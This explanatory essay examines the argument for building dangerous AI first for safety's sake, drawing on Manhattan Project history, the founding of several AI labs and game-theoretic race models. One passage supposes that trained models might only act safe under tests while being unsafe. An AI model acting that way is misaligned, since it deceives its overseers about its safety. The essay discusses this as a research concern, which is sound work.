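# Building a dangerous technology first in order to make it safe, and why this may increase the risk

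## What does it mean to race for the sake of safety?

Racing for the sake of safety means trying to develop a dangerous technology before others do, in the belief that they would handle it less carefully. Physicists who feared a German atomic bomb gave this reason for building an American one. Some artificial intelligence (AI) companies were founded on the same reasoning. The best known is Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees started in 2021 and which makes the Claude models. *Claude's Constitution*, a statement of how Anthropic wants those models to behave, calls the company's position a "calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, the company argues, it is better to have developers who care about safety among the leaders than to leave the field to developers who care less about it.

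By late 2026 people inside and outside the company were openly disputing that bet. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, and admitted that being ahead "also accelerates the field". A few hours later the heads of OpenAI proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass humans, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Four days earlier a former Anthropic employee, Shaya Zarkesh, had written in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) that he found the company's net effect on the world hard to justify, in part because it had sped up the race. Amodei and Zarkesh both want the leading developers to slow down, but they disagree about whether having a careful developer at the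 front has made the danger smaller or larger.

### How this race differs from others

People who race for safety hurry to build a technology because it is dangerous, and would prefer that nobody had to hurry. Anthropic, for example, concedes that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably be developing AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. A firm in an ordinary commercial race hurries because the early seller takes most of the profit, and it would be glad to learn that its product was harmless. A government in an arms race wants its weapon to be dangerous, but only to its enemies.

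Evidence that a product is dangerous normally gives its maker a reason to stop, but for a developer racing for the sake of safety, it can strengthen the case for building the technology before someone careless does. This motive would weaken if the developer's rivals became equally careful or stopped.

Real companies have mixed motives. In TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026), Samuel Marks, who leads research on overseeing AI systems at Anthropic, said developers persist because of both commercial incentives and a belief that they are racing less responsible rivals. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic prompted the remark, said his colleagues are convinced that no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves. Amodei rejects part of this picture. He uses "race to the top" to mean competition in which one developer's good practice pushes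 the others to match it, and he denies that this amounts to rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he also holds that authoritarian states must not build AI first, which is closer to the reasoning of an arms race. Observers cannot separate these motives by watching how fast a company moves, but they can get better evidence from what it does when speed and safety conflict.

### Frontier, lead and acceleration

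The frontier means the most capable AI systems at a given time, and also the developers who build them. In April 2026 it included Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #163* that the model had found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser.

A lead is the time by which one developer is ahead of the next. Amodei estimates in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that only a few months usually separate the American companies from one another, and that Chinese models seldom trail them by more than six to twelve months. A developer can use its lead to slow down and work on safety before a rival catches up. A company three months ahead that pauses development for six weeks uses up half of its lead if the rival keeps its pace.

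Acceleration means bringing a dangerous capability about earlier than it would otherwise have arrived. It is hard to measure because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a careful company demonstrates a capability in January and a rival matches it in June. Those dates don't show whether the demonstration sped up the rival. If the rival would otherwise have needed until December, the demonstration sped it up by six months. If the rival would have got there in June anyway, the demonstration didn't speed it up at all, although the capability still entered the world five months early, in the careful company's hands.

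For the same reason, a fast pace does not by itself show acceleration. WPXI reported that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in late 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. That estimate compares Anthropic with its own past, but showing acceleration requires comparing the world with one in which Anthropic had stayed out.

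METR's researchers attributed much of the faster pace to help from AI. This is an early form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Anthropic has said it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable, with safety and security work exempt. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is sceptical of the rule because the company decides which work counts as safety. Recursive self-improvement matters to the argument for racing because the developer with the best model may also have the best research assistant. A lead of a few months could then become a much larger gap in capability, so developers would have more to gain from being first and more to lose by pausing.

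Competition can also reduce safety. In a race to the bottom, each developer drops precautions because the others might. In the sequence Grey and Segerie (2025) describe in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, one company cuts its safety testing to release sooner, which improves its expected position and worsens everyone else's. The others cut their testing to keep up, and all of them end up with less safety than they wanted and roughly the same places in the race. Drug companies also compete hard, but this rarely happens to them because regulators demand extensive testing before sale, courts can impose large damages, and doctors and patients prefer medicines with a proven record. Grey and Segerie judge that AI development lacks most of these safeguards.

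### The five premises

Written out in full, the build-it-first argument has five premises:

1. The technology is coming, whoever abstains.
2. Who builds it first, and how, affects how dangerous it is.
3. We are more careful than the others.
4. We can get there first, or near it.
5. Our taking part does not add more danger than our care removes.

A critic needs to break only one of them, and different critics choose different ones.

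Coxon challenged the premise that the race is inevitable. He asked researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway", or call for different conditions. Part of his point is that believing the premise can help make it true, because each developer cites the others' work as proof that abstaining is useless, and they cite its work in turn. The blogger Scott Alexander defends a version of the premise. He coined the label SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", and objects that people who urge this course have no plan for what happens if the race goes on without them. Mowshowitz, in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, answers that resignations accompanied by public warnings plainly do work. Both men support a global pause, so they differ mainly over what to do while there is none. The premise therefore depends on what a careful developer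 could do other than race, and on whether anyone would follow. Earlier attempts to build a feared technology first offer a check on how accurately the people involved judged their rivals.

Who builds an AI system probably matters for present systems, because the developer chooses the safeguards, the tests and whether to hold a model back. It is doubtful that this still matters for systems far more capable than people if nobody knows how to make them safe. Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, said in response to Coxon that the company does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, alignment being the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent. If careful and careless developers would both fail, it matters little which of them gets there first. Mowshowitz takes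 a similar position in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, where he regards even the "top" of Anthropic's race to the top as badly inadequate. Whether a careful developer in the lead would lower the total risk therefore depends on how hard the safety problem is.

In the third premise, a developer judges itself to be safer than its rivals. Several companies can each believe that they are the most careful, but at most one of them can be right. Being more careful than a reckless rival is also a low standard. Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, granted that people at Anthropic understand the stakes better, but still judged that neither company was acting responsibly. Believing that it is the safest may also distort how a developer compares its own safety with that of its rivals.

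It is unclear how near the front a developer must be to make the technology safer. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz reproduces the critic Nathan Calvin's complaint about Anthropic's remark that "you can't do safety from second place", which the company made after the White House and leading AI companies agreed a voluntary safety accord in September 2026. Amodei later took a softer position, accepting that a company can raise others' standards from behind, though with less influence. Mowshowitz responds that if second place or joint first is enough, the case for pushing the frontier forward is much weaker. A developer must also remain careful while staying near the front, so the strategy depends partly on what happens to safety commitments when rivals keep going.

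The argument needs its last premise, because the conclusion can be false even when the other four are true. To use invented numbers, suppose that a careless developer with no competitor would build the technology with a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, and that only the first to finish matters. A careful developer then enters, with an even chance of finishing first and a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe if it does. The total risk falls to 15 per cent. Now suppose that competition makes both hurry, raising the careless developer's figure to 30 per cent and the careful one's to 12. The total risk is then 21 per cent, slightly higher than if the careful developer had stayed out, even though it is still much safer than its rival and still has an even chance of finishing first.

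Anthropic recognized this danger early, writing in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it must make every effort to keep safety-motivated research from speeding up the deployment of dangerous technologies. Zarkesh argues that it failed to do so. Judging between them requires knowing how one more competitor, even a careful one, changes a race, and whether the safety-focused laboratories have sped up AI development.

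### First to have it, first to release it, first to understand it

"First" is ambiguous in all of this, and the ambiguity affects both what a careful developer gains and what it costs everyone else.

A developer can be the first to have a capability and keep it to itself. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research rather than release it to the public. It began to deploy Claude once the gap with the public state of the art had narrowed, which implies that Claude had been ahead of what the public could use. In 2026, Anthropic similarly gave its Mythos model to cybersecurity companies so that they could fix flaws in the world's critical software before others found them. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei later wrote that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up a significant part of its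 lead of several months.

Being first to release a model has different effects from being first to train one. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, months after Anthropic had trained Claude. A release brings revenue and users. It also shows rivals and investors what is possible and what people will pay for, so it is a more obvious way to speed up the race than training a model and keeping it private. Secrecy does not remove the risk, since rivals may hear of a result or steal the model.

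Being first to understand a system is the sense of "first" closest to the purpose of racing for safety, but a developer can build a system without understanding it. In 2023, Anthropic expected that its methods might produce models that appeared safe even under very hard tests, whether they really were safe or were only acting safe. The company hoped to tell the two apart through mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a network is doing from its internal computations. A laboratory that had not solved this problem could be first to have a system, and first to sell it, without knowing whether the system was safe.

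The argument for building in order to understand is that some of the relevant facts may be learned only from the most advanced systems. Anthropic argued that the most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that researchers need to see how those methods change as models grow. It added that if the danger is real, convincing proof of it would probably have to come from large models too. These are reasons for having a capable system but not, on their face, for releasing it or having it before anyone else.

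Money and influence connect them. Anthropic describes commercial success as central to its mission because it pays for research on frontier models and gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms. A developer that follows this plan needs customers, so it has to release models good enough to compete. These releases fund the work but are also the main source of the harm its critics fear, even though most of the benefit the developer seeks comes from having and understanding a system.

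## Why have people who feared a technology tried to build it first?

### The bomb that was meant to stop a German bomb

Both sides of the AI argument use the atomic bomb as a precedent more than any other. The effort to build it began after chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in 1938. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, many people then believed that Germany might have as much as a two-year lead in developing a nuclear weapon. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist, was one of the most worried. He had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and, according to *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022), kept it secret for six years. In the summer of 1939 he asked Albert Einstein to help him warn the American government.

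Einstein's warning to Roosevelt was more tentative than its reputation suggests. In *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt*, Einstein (1939) wrote that physicists would almost certainly achieve a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium soon, but that a bomb was "much less certain". A bomb might be too heavy for an aircraft, although one carried into a port by boat could destroy the port. He noted that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over, and that the son of a senior German official worked at a Berlin institute that was repeating American uranium research. He did not claim that Germany was building a bomb. He asked Roosevelt for a trusted go-between, a supply of uranium ore and money to speed up experiments limited by university budgets, but did not ask him to build a bomb. The economist Alexander Sachs, who had worked on the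 letter with Einstein and Szilard, delivered it on 11 October. Roosevelt approved an atomic programme two years later.

Fear of a German atomic bomb grew faster than the evidence for one. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the American project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, he would expect them to be dropping atomic bombs in 1943. He had no intelligence about the German work, and assumed that German physicists were as able as his own and had started earlier. The assumption was sensible, but it also supported his case for putting more effort into his own project. In the same month, Belfield writes, the German leadership decided against a full bomb programme. Its advisers expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and other weapons needed the materials and workers. German physicists continued modest research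 into reactors.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, worked on the bomb in Britain and later at Los Alamos, the American project's weapons laboratory. In a passage reproduced in *leaving manhatten project* (Miller, 2005), he explained that he wanted the Allies to have a bomb so that they could threaten to retaliate if Germany used one. He never envisaged that they would use it, even against Germany. On this reasoning, the Allies did not strictly need to finish first, but they needed to avoid finishing long after the Germans.

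### What the Allies learned, and why they carried on

British scientists learned as early as the summer of 1943 that Germany was not going to get a bomb, according to the Federation of American Scientists (1994), though other accounts put the British conclusion at the end of that year. The British could easily follow the movements of Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading nuclear physicist, which suggested that he was not running a secret crash programme. They also saw no sign of the factories such a programme would need.

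In January 1944 General Leslie Groves, who directed the American project, agreed that a German atomic weapon was unlikely, but he would not treat the question as settled while some reports, such as those of German uranium supplies, remained unexplained. His caution was reasonable, since failing to find a secret programme does not prove that there isn't one. But it also meant that the project could go on until someone proved that Germany was not building a bomb, which nobody could do before Germany fell.

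Meanwhile, officials began to speak of a race with the enemy in the past tense. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told members of Congress in February 1944 that the country was probably in such a race. In June he told some of them that it had been in a serious race early in the effort. In November a scientific intelligence team called Alsos entered Strasbourg behind the advancing army. According to HistoryNet, its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, found papers there that included correspondence with Heisenberg. Goudsmit concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to have one in a reasonable time. Groves seems to have wanted more confirmation, which came in the spring of 1945.

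By then the bomb had other purposes. Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American wartime research, had told Roosevelt in 1943 that the emphasis of the work would change if the target were Japan. In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies. The historian Barton Bernstein has questioned Rotblat's memory, and the biographer Andrew Brown has suggested that Groves may have been testing his loyalty. But Groves testified in 1954 that from about two weeks after he took charge of the project, he had regarded Russia as the enemy and run the project on that basis.

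Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project without having had access to the Strasbourg papers. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, he explained that once he saw how much labour and money the Americans needed, he could not believe that Germany would build a bomb while losing a war. Late in 1944 he also heard that the Germans had abandoned their project, and he asked to go home. Security officers produced a dossier accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. He showed that much of it was invented, and the chief of intelligence conceded that it was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. He sailed on Christmas Eve, and the official explanation was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. The museum describes him as the only scientist who left the project for moral reasons.

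Rotblat later asked why the others had stayed, since fear of Germany had been the main motive for many of them. The most common answer was curiosity: they wanted to see whether their calculations were right, and would join the debate about using the bomb after the test. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the work should have stopped, but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that all three groups together were a minority, and that most of the scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work. He was recalling this forty years later, and had reason to think well of his own choice to leave. Still, Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*, also finds that fear of a German bomb was fading from 1943, and that many project scientists had begun to worry instead about what would come after the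 war.

The project therefore continued after many of its scientists' original reason for joining no longer applied. By the time there was good evidence about Germany, the United States had built the factories and hired the people, and its leaders had found new uses for the weapon. The one scientist who left because the original reason was gone could not tell his colleagues why, so his decision had little chance of influencing theirs.

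Scientists still had good reason to fear a German bomb in 1939. Fission had been discovered in Germany, which had the physicists and access to uranium, and its government was about to start a war of conquest. Belfield, who calls the race a mistake, accepts that taking part in the early years was defensible. But he argues that the émigré scientists' advocacy brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade, because after the war the United States would have found it hard to justify a project that cost 0.4 per cent of national income in its peak year. He adds that the Soviet Union caught up in four years only through extensive spying on the American work. The decade is a guess, and a government at war that knew a bomb was feasible might have built one whatever the émigrés said.

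Belfield finds the same mistake elsewhere. In the late 1950s American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961, and the United States hurried to build its own. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a military research institute, believed he was helping to prevent a nuclear attack. In 1961 a new estimate put the Soviet force at four missiles, when the United States had about forty. Belfield's other examples are a supposed shortage of American bombers a few years earlier and the Soviet biological weapons programme of the 1970s. He picked these cases because the racers were wrong, so they can't show how often racers are wrong. He also mentions cases where a country underestimated its rival, such as the American belief that the Soviets would need a decade to build an atomic bomb.

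### The Singularity Institute and DeepMind

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded the first organisation in this line of AI developers, the Singularity Institute, in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. They wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. They assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality, so they did not start out fearing the technology. Yudkowsky then began to examine that assumption and came to think that designers would have to build good intentions into a machine. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) set out design features for a benevolent AI and discussed how its psychology might differ from a human one.

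The institute still meant to build the system itself. In an early announcement, published in the Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, Yudkowsky said its long-term purpose was to design and teach a "seed AI", a program able to understand and improve itself, that would become the first AI to surpass humans. He also said the institute was starting to promote friendly AI to other projects. If the first such system was going to shape everything after it, building it first would be a more certain plan than persuading every other builder to make theirs friendly. The institute never built its seed AI. It later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Yudkowsky became one of the best-known advocates of halting the development of superintelligence.

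Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, who both gave money to the institute, were also early investors in DeepMind, a company that did build advanced AI. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in London in 2010. Legg was already worried about AI, and in a 2011 interview he ranked it as his number one risk for the century. Elon Musk also invested, and later said he had done it to keep an eye on the field rather than to make money. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders got Google to promise to set up an ethics board.

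DeepMind is a weaker example of building a technology first out of fear than the laboratories that came after it. Its founders spoke mainly of the scientific goal of understanding intelligence and using it to solve other problems, and they were not responding to any particular rival. The fear was clearer among its investors, who wanted the work done by people they knew and whose concerns they shared.

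### OpenAI and the fear of Google

Google's ownership of DeepMind alarmed Musk. By his account, he had argued about AI with his friend Larry Page, one of Google's founders, and concluded that Page did not take safety seriously enough. Page reportedly called him a "speciesist" for siding with humans over digital minds. Accounts of the argument give different dates for it.

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start "a Manhattan Project for AI" and suggested that a nonprofit could hold the technology for the world, while the people building it would get start-up-style pay if it worked. Musk replied that it was probably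 worth a conversation. The emails became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI.

Altman's message contains the core of the build-it-first argument, though he doesn't say what Google would do wrong. A month later he wrote that the aim was to create the first general AI and use it "for individual empowerment", with safety as a "first-class requirement". By November he was planning bylaws requiring the board's consent before the organisation released any technology that might endanger humanity.

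OpenAI's founders feared concentrated power at least as much as carelessness. In February 2016 Musk told Greg Brockman, another founder, that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it would be very bad if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He hoped to prevent this by spreading AI widely. While preparing for a magazine article, Brockman similarly suggested that if many agents had about the same capabilities, they could keep any one bad actor in check. Rotblat had wanted a bomb for a similar reason, though he had in mind a balance between two sides rather than many. The idea depends on defence keeping up with attack, which is far from certain with AI.

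In January 2016, when OpenAI was a few weeks old, a correspondent whose name was removed from the published emails warned Musk that publishing AI research openly might increase the danger, and sent him an essay by Scott Alexander to explain why. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, summarised the worry. If AI improves very suddenly, and a safe system is harder to build than an unsafe one, then publishing everything helps an unscrupulous person with enough computers to build the unsafe one. He answered that OpenAI could become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that sharing was the right policy for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup", so the founders had accepted the critics' main point but postponed acting on it.

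OpenAI had set out to offset Google's power, but it soon needed more money to match that power first. In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that one of Google's research groups had around 100,000 graphics processors, the chips that train AI models. OpenAI had a cluster of 600, and he wanted 5,000 as soon as possible. He wrote that OpenAI needed the best results in the field each year and an overwhelming advantage in hardware to be in the business of building *safe* general AI.

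These figures also show a difference from the atomic case. Germany was not building a bomb, but Google was building advanced AI and had far more computing power than OpenAI. If OpenAI's founders misjudged Google, their mistake was probably about how dangerous it was. Hassabis led the project they feared, and he and Legg had taken the risks of AI seriously for years. Musk and Altman might have tried to strengthen the safeguards inside Google, but outsiders would have had little power to enforce them, and a promised ethics board offered little protection if Google's leaders lost interest in it.

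### From OpenAI to its rivals

The founders of OpenAI soon applied the same suspicion to one another. OpenAI (2024), which published a collection of emails in response to Musk's lawsuit, says he demanded majority ownership, absolute control and the post of chief executive when the founders discussed turning the nonprofit into a company. In September 2017, Brockman and Sutskever told him that they wanted to avoid "an AGI dictatorship" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). They wrote that they shared his worry that Hassabis might create one, so it was a bad idea to set up a structure in which Musk could become a dictator himself. In the same message, they told Altman that they had not been able to trust his judgement fully. Musk left the board in early 2018. OpenAI chose documents that serve its side of the lawsuit, but the passages about dictatorship and trust come from emails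 written at the time.

Anthropic came next, in 2021. Amodei has said that the colleagues who left OpenAI with him believed that models would keep improving as they grew, and that growth alone would not make them safe. He denies that OpenAI's deal with Microsoft drove them out. He has said it is more productive to carry out your own vision with people you trust than to argue with someone else's. OpenAI had also promised to put safety first, and its 2018 charter pledged to stop competing with another project and help it in some circumstances. The people who left were judging whether they could rely on its leaders to keep those promises.

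Musk started xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. He presented xAI as a third option beside OpenAI and Google. He argued that an AI devoted to understanding the universe would be unlikely to destroy humans, because they are an interesting part of it. Sutskever took part in the OpenAI board's brief removal of Altman in November 2023, and in June 2024 he founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They promised to build nothing else until they had a safe superintelligence, so that short-term commercial pressure could not distort the work. They also said they would advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead.

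So OpenAI arose from distrust of Google, and three more laboratories arose wholly or partly from distrust of OpenAI. The founders say that each group saw a real failing in the existing leaders and could do more about it with a laboratory of its own. Someone who has lost an argument about safety inside a company does have few other ways to act on their concerns at scale. Critics say this reasoning has no natural stopping point, because any group that trusts itself more than the current leaders can use it, and each new laboratory gives the next group one more rival to distrust. Many critics who have read the 2015 emails conclude that OpenAI's founders would have done less harm by staying out, even if they were right that AI was coming.

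The number of laboratories slightly overstates the effect of founding new ones. Sutskever came to OpenAI from Google, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, so the new laboratories grew partly by taking people from existing ones. But they also brought in investors and computing power that might otherwise have gone elsewhere. Whether they made AI arrive sooner is a separate question from why they were founded.

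### Other motives

Money explains some of the same facts. During the 2017 negotiations, Brockman and Sutskever admitted to Musk and Altman that they had let the idea of a financial return two or three years away drive their decisions, and that this was why they had not pressed the issue of control. This is unusually good evidence because they wrote it privately and against their own interest. But other emails show that one of OpenAI's first researchers had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook, while the founding team's salaries were $275,000 plus some Y Combinator stock. People who wanted only money had an easier way to get it in 2015, although not necessarily after 2023.

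Curiosity and prestige are harder to document, since few people give them as reasons for doing something dangerous. At Los Alamos, though, Rotblat heard curiosity more often than any other explanation. Ellsberg and his colleagues at RAND believed they were saving the world. He remembered this belief as "an enlivening burden" and said he would have worked there without pay. Belfield thinks people who work on AI risk will recognise that atmosphere. Even a sincere sense of mission can make people reluctant to learn that the mission is unnecessary.

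One way to separate the motives is to see what people do when the danger they cited recedes. When this happened at Los Alamos, one man left. OpenAI originally feared that Google would build artificial general intelligence alone, which had become much less likely by the end of 2023, when several companies had competitive models. OpenAI carried on, which was reasonable if it still thought that Google or someone worse might build it first. It could also point to China as a rival. Musk had raised that threat in July 2017, when he forwarded an article about Beijing's plans for AI, and Brockman had agreed with him. In December 2024 OpenAI said it was critical that the United States remain the global leader in AI.

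## How does one more competitor, even a careful one, change a race?

OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence each added a competitor to a race that worried their founders. Whether a newcomer makes such a race more dangerous depends partly on how the existing developers respond, and researchers have built simple mathematical models of that response. The models show which way a newcomer pushes everyone else's choices, and under what conditions. They don't measure the danger of the real race, because the researchers chose the numbers for illustration.

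### A race between equal teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI, and much of the later work builds on this model or disputes it. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. When μ is small, capability affects the score less than safety does, so a weak team can overtake a strong one by taking fewer precautions.

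A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, or how much the team minds losing. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who builds the AI as long as it works. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation of AI researchers in 2013, who knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Since all the teams are in the same position, they all choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n.

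If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, the chance that its best rival was ahead by less than ε. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to the team, because either AI would work with probability s, and the team values its own success e more than the rival's. The expected gain is therefore ε × s × e/μ. The team loses only in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway, because its AI's chance of failing rises by ε. The expected loss is ε/n.

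Teams cut their safety until the gain from cutting further equals the loss, which happens at s = μ/(ne). Safety cannot exceed 1, so the full result is s = min(1, μ/(ne)), which matches the paper's formula. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The chance of disaster is 1 − s.

Adding teams to the race makes each one less likely to win, so its own carelessness is less likely to matter, while the gain from cutting corners stays the same. With μ and e both at 0.5, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, three choose 0.33 and five choose 0.2. The chance of disaster rises from 50 per cent to 67 and then 80.

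Every team takes full precautions as long as n, the number of teams, is no larger than μ/e, so adding a team within that limit does not reduce safety. If μ is 2 and e is 0.5, four teams can race safely, and a fifth lowers safety to 0.8. Enmity, e, matters as much as the number of teams because the formula depends on their product. If μ is 0.5 and there are two teams, a third would leave safety at 0.5 if its arrival also reduced enmity from 0.5 to 0.33. A laboratory founded out of distrust of the leaders is more likely to increase enmity than to reduce it.

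### Adding a careful team, or making an existing one careful

The teams in the paper's model are all alike, so it does not cover the newcomer in the build-it-first argument. The calculations below add one to the model. They keep μ and e at 0.5 and assume that no team knows any team's capability, including its own.

Suppose that a third team always takes full precautions. It scores between −1 and −0.5, while the other two, at a safety level of 0.5, score between −0.5 and 0, so the careful team never wins. The others therefore have no reason to respond to it, and the chance of disaster stays at 50 per cent. If the third team plays to win instead, all three settle at a safety level of 0.33 and the chance of disaster rises to 67 per cent.

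In this model, a fully careful newcomer does no harm only because it has no chance of winning, which also means it does no good. The build-it-first argument calls for a developer at or near the front. A company that must release competitive models to pay for its research is more like the team that plays to win.

If one of the two original teams becomes careful and no third team enters, the total chance of disaster falls from 50 per cent to about 6, provided the rival believes that the careful team will always take full precautions. The rival's best response is then to raise its own safety from 0.5 to about 0.91, because it no longer has to outdo a team that is cutting corners, and because losing to a team that is certain to build a safe AI is much better for it than a disaster. The rival still wins about two races in three. Anthropic's founders chose to add a team rather than go on arguing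 inside OpenAI. In this model, changing OpenAI would have been far better, if they could have done it.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that additional racers make things worse. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and each firm spends a larger share on speed as more firms enter. If one firm can convincingly commit to moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too, according to a summary by the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026).

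Their conclusion about adding a cautious competitor is more hopeful than that of the simple extension above. A government project that put safety first could, in some circumstances, make private firms more careful. One likely reason is that speed in their model only improves a firm's chance of finishing first, so a slow entrant might still win and the others have to take it into account. But a public project designed to put safety ahead of speed is very different from a start-up that needs investors.

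Dziuda and her colleagues also find that firms expect to gain from reaching AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical number. Above it, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because a firm that stays out would suffer in a disaster anyway and may as well try to win. The researchers think this may explain why some company leaders warn about AI while building it as fast as they can. Extra money always brings AGI sooner. Below the critical number, it can also make AGI safer, because firms spend some of it on safety, but above that number it makes AGI more dangerous.

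### Why knowing more about rivals can raise the danger

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams take the most care when they know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. Suppose each team learns only its own. A team with a low capability knows it will probably lose, so it risks little by cutting its precautions. Stronger teams then have to cut theirs to stay ahead. In equilibrium, a team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/(ne − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of teams and e is the enmity between them. With two teams, and with e and the maximum capability μ both at 0.5, even the strongest possible team chooses a safety level of only 0.33.

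Now suppose that everyone's capability is public, and that the best team is ahead of the next by Δ. To overtake a leader whose safety is s, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). These are equal when s = Δ/e, so this is the highest safety the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake it. With e at 0.5, a lead of 0.1 allows a safety level of 0.2, and a lead of 0.25 allows 0.5. This is a simple version of using a lead for safety. A third team narrows the average gap between the best two from 0.17 to 0.125, which lowers the safety the leader can maintain on average.

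With μ and e both at 0.5, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Three teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 67% |
| Only its own capability | 78% | 81% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 75% |

Adding a third team increases the danger in every row, but it would not do so for every value of μ. An extra team can reduce the danger when capability matters much more than precautions and each team knows only its own capability. With μ at 4, a third team lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7 per cent to 3.1 per cent, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

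The table also shows that more information can make a race safer. Teams that know everything are safer than teams that know only their own capability, though Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that the order depends on how hostile the teams are. In their model, the highest score always wins, however small the margin. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck also affect who wins. Public information is then usually safer than private information. Rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less, although those who discover that they are close drop most of their precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues also note that a competitor who overestimates its rival may put too much into capability and too little into safety. Arthur Compton ran this risk in 1942 when he overestimated the German physicists.

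The newcomer's position also matters. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model two states that can either use a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. The laggard waits if it is far behind or only moderately hostile to the leader. If it is very hostile and not far behind, it is willing to cut corners, because taking the risk is its only chance of winning. In that case, the danger falls if the laggard catches up. So a new competitor that narrows the gap could make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on how hostile the rivals are to each other.

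Stafford and his colleagues found that developers who share safety research may help less than they hope. Making a technology safer can tempt competitors to deploy a more powerful and more dangerous version than they would otherwise have risked, which can cancel some or all of the benefit. Beyond a certain level of safety, however, further improvements lower the total risk.

### When each side would hold back if the other did

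People often call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma, in which two developers would both prefer both holding back to both racing, yet each does better by racing whatever the other does. Trust doesn't solve this, since a developer that was certain its rival would hold back would still race. Only a change in the payoffs or the threat of later punishment can get both to hold back.

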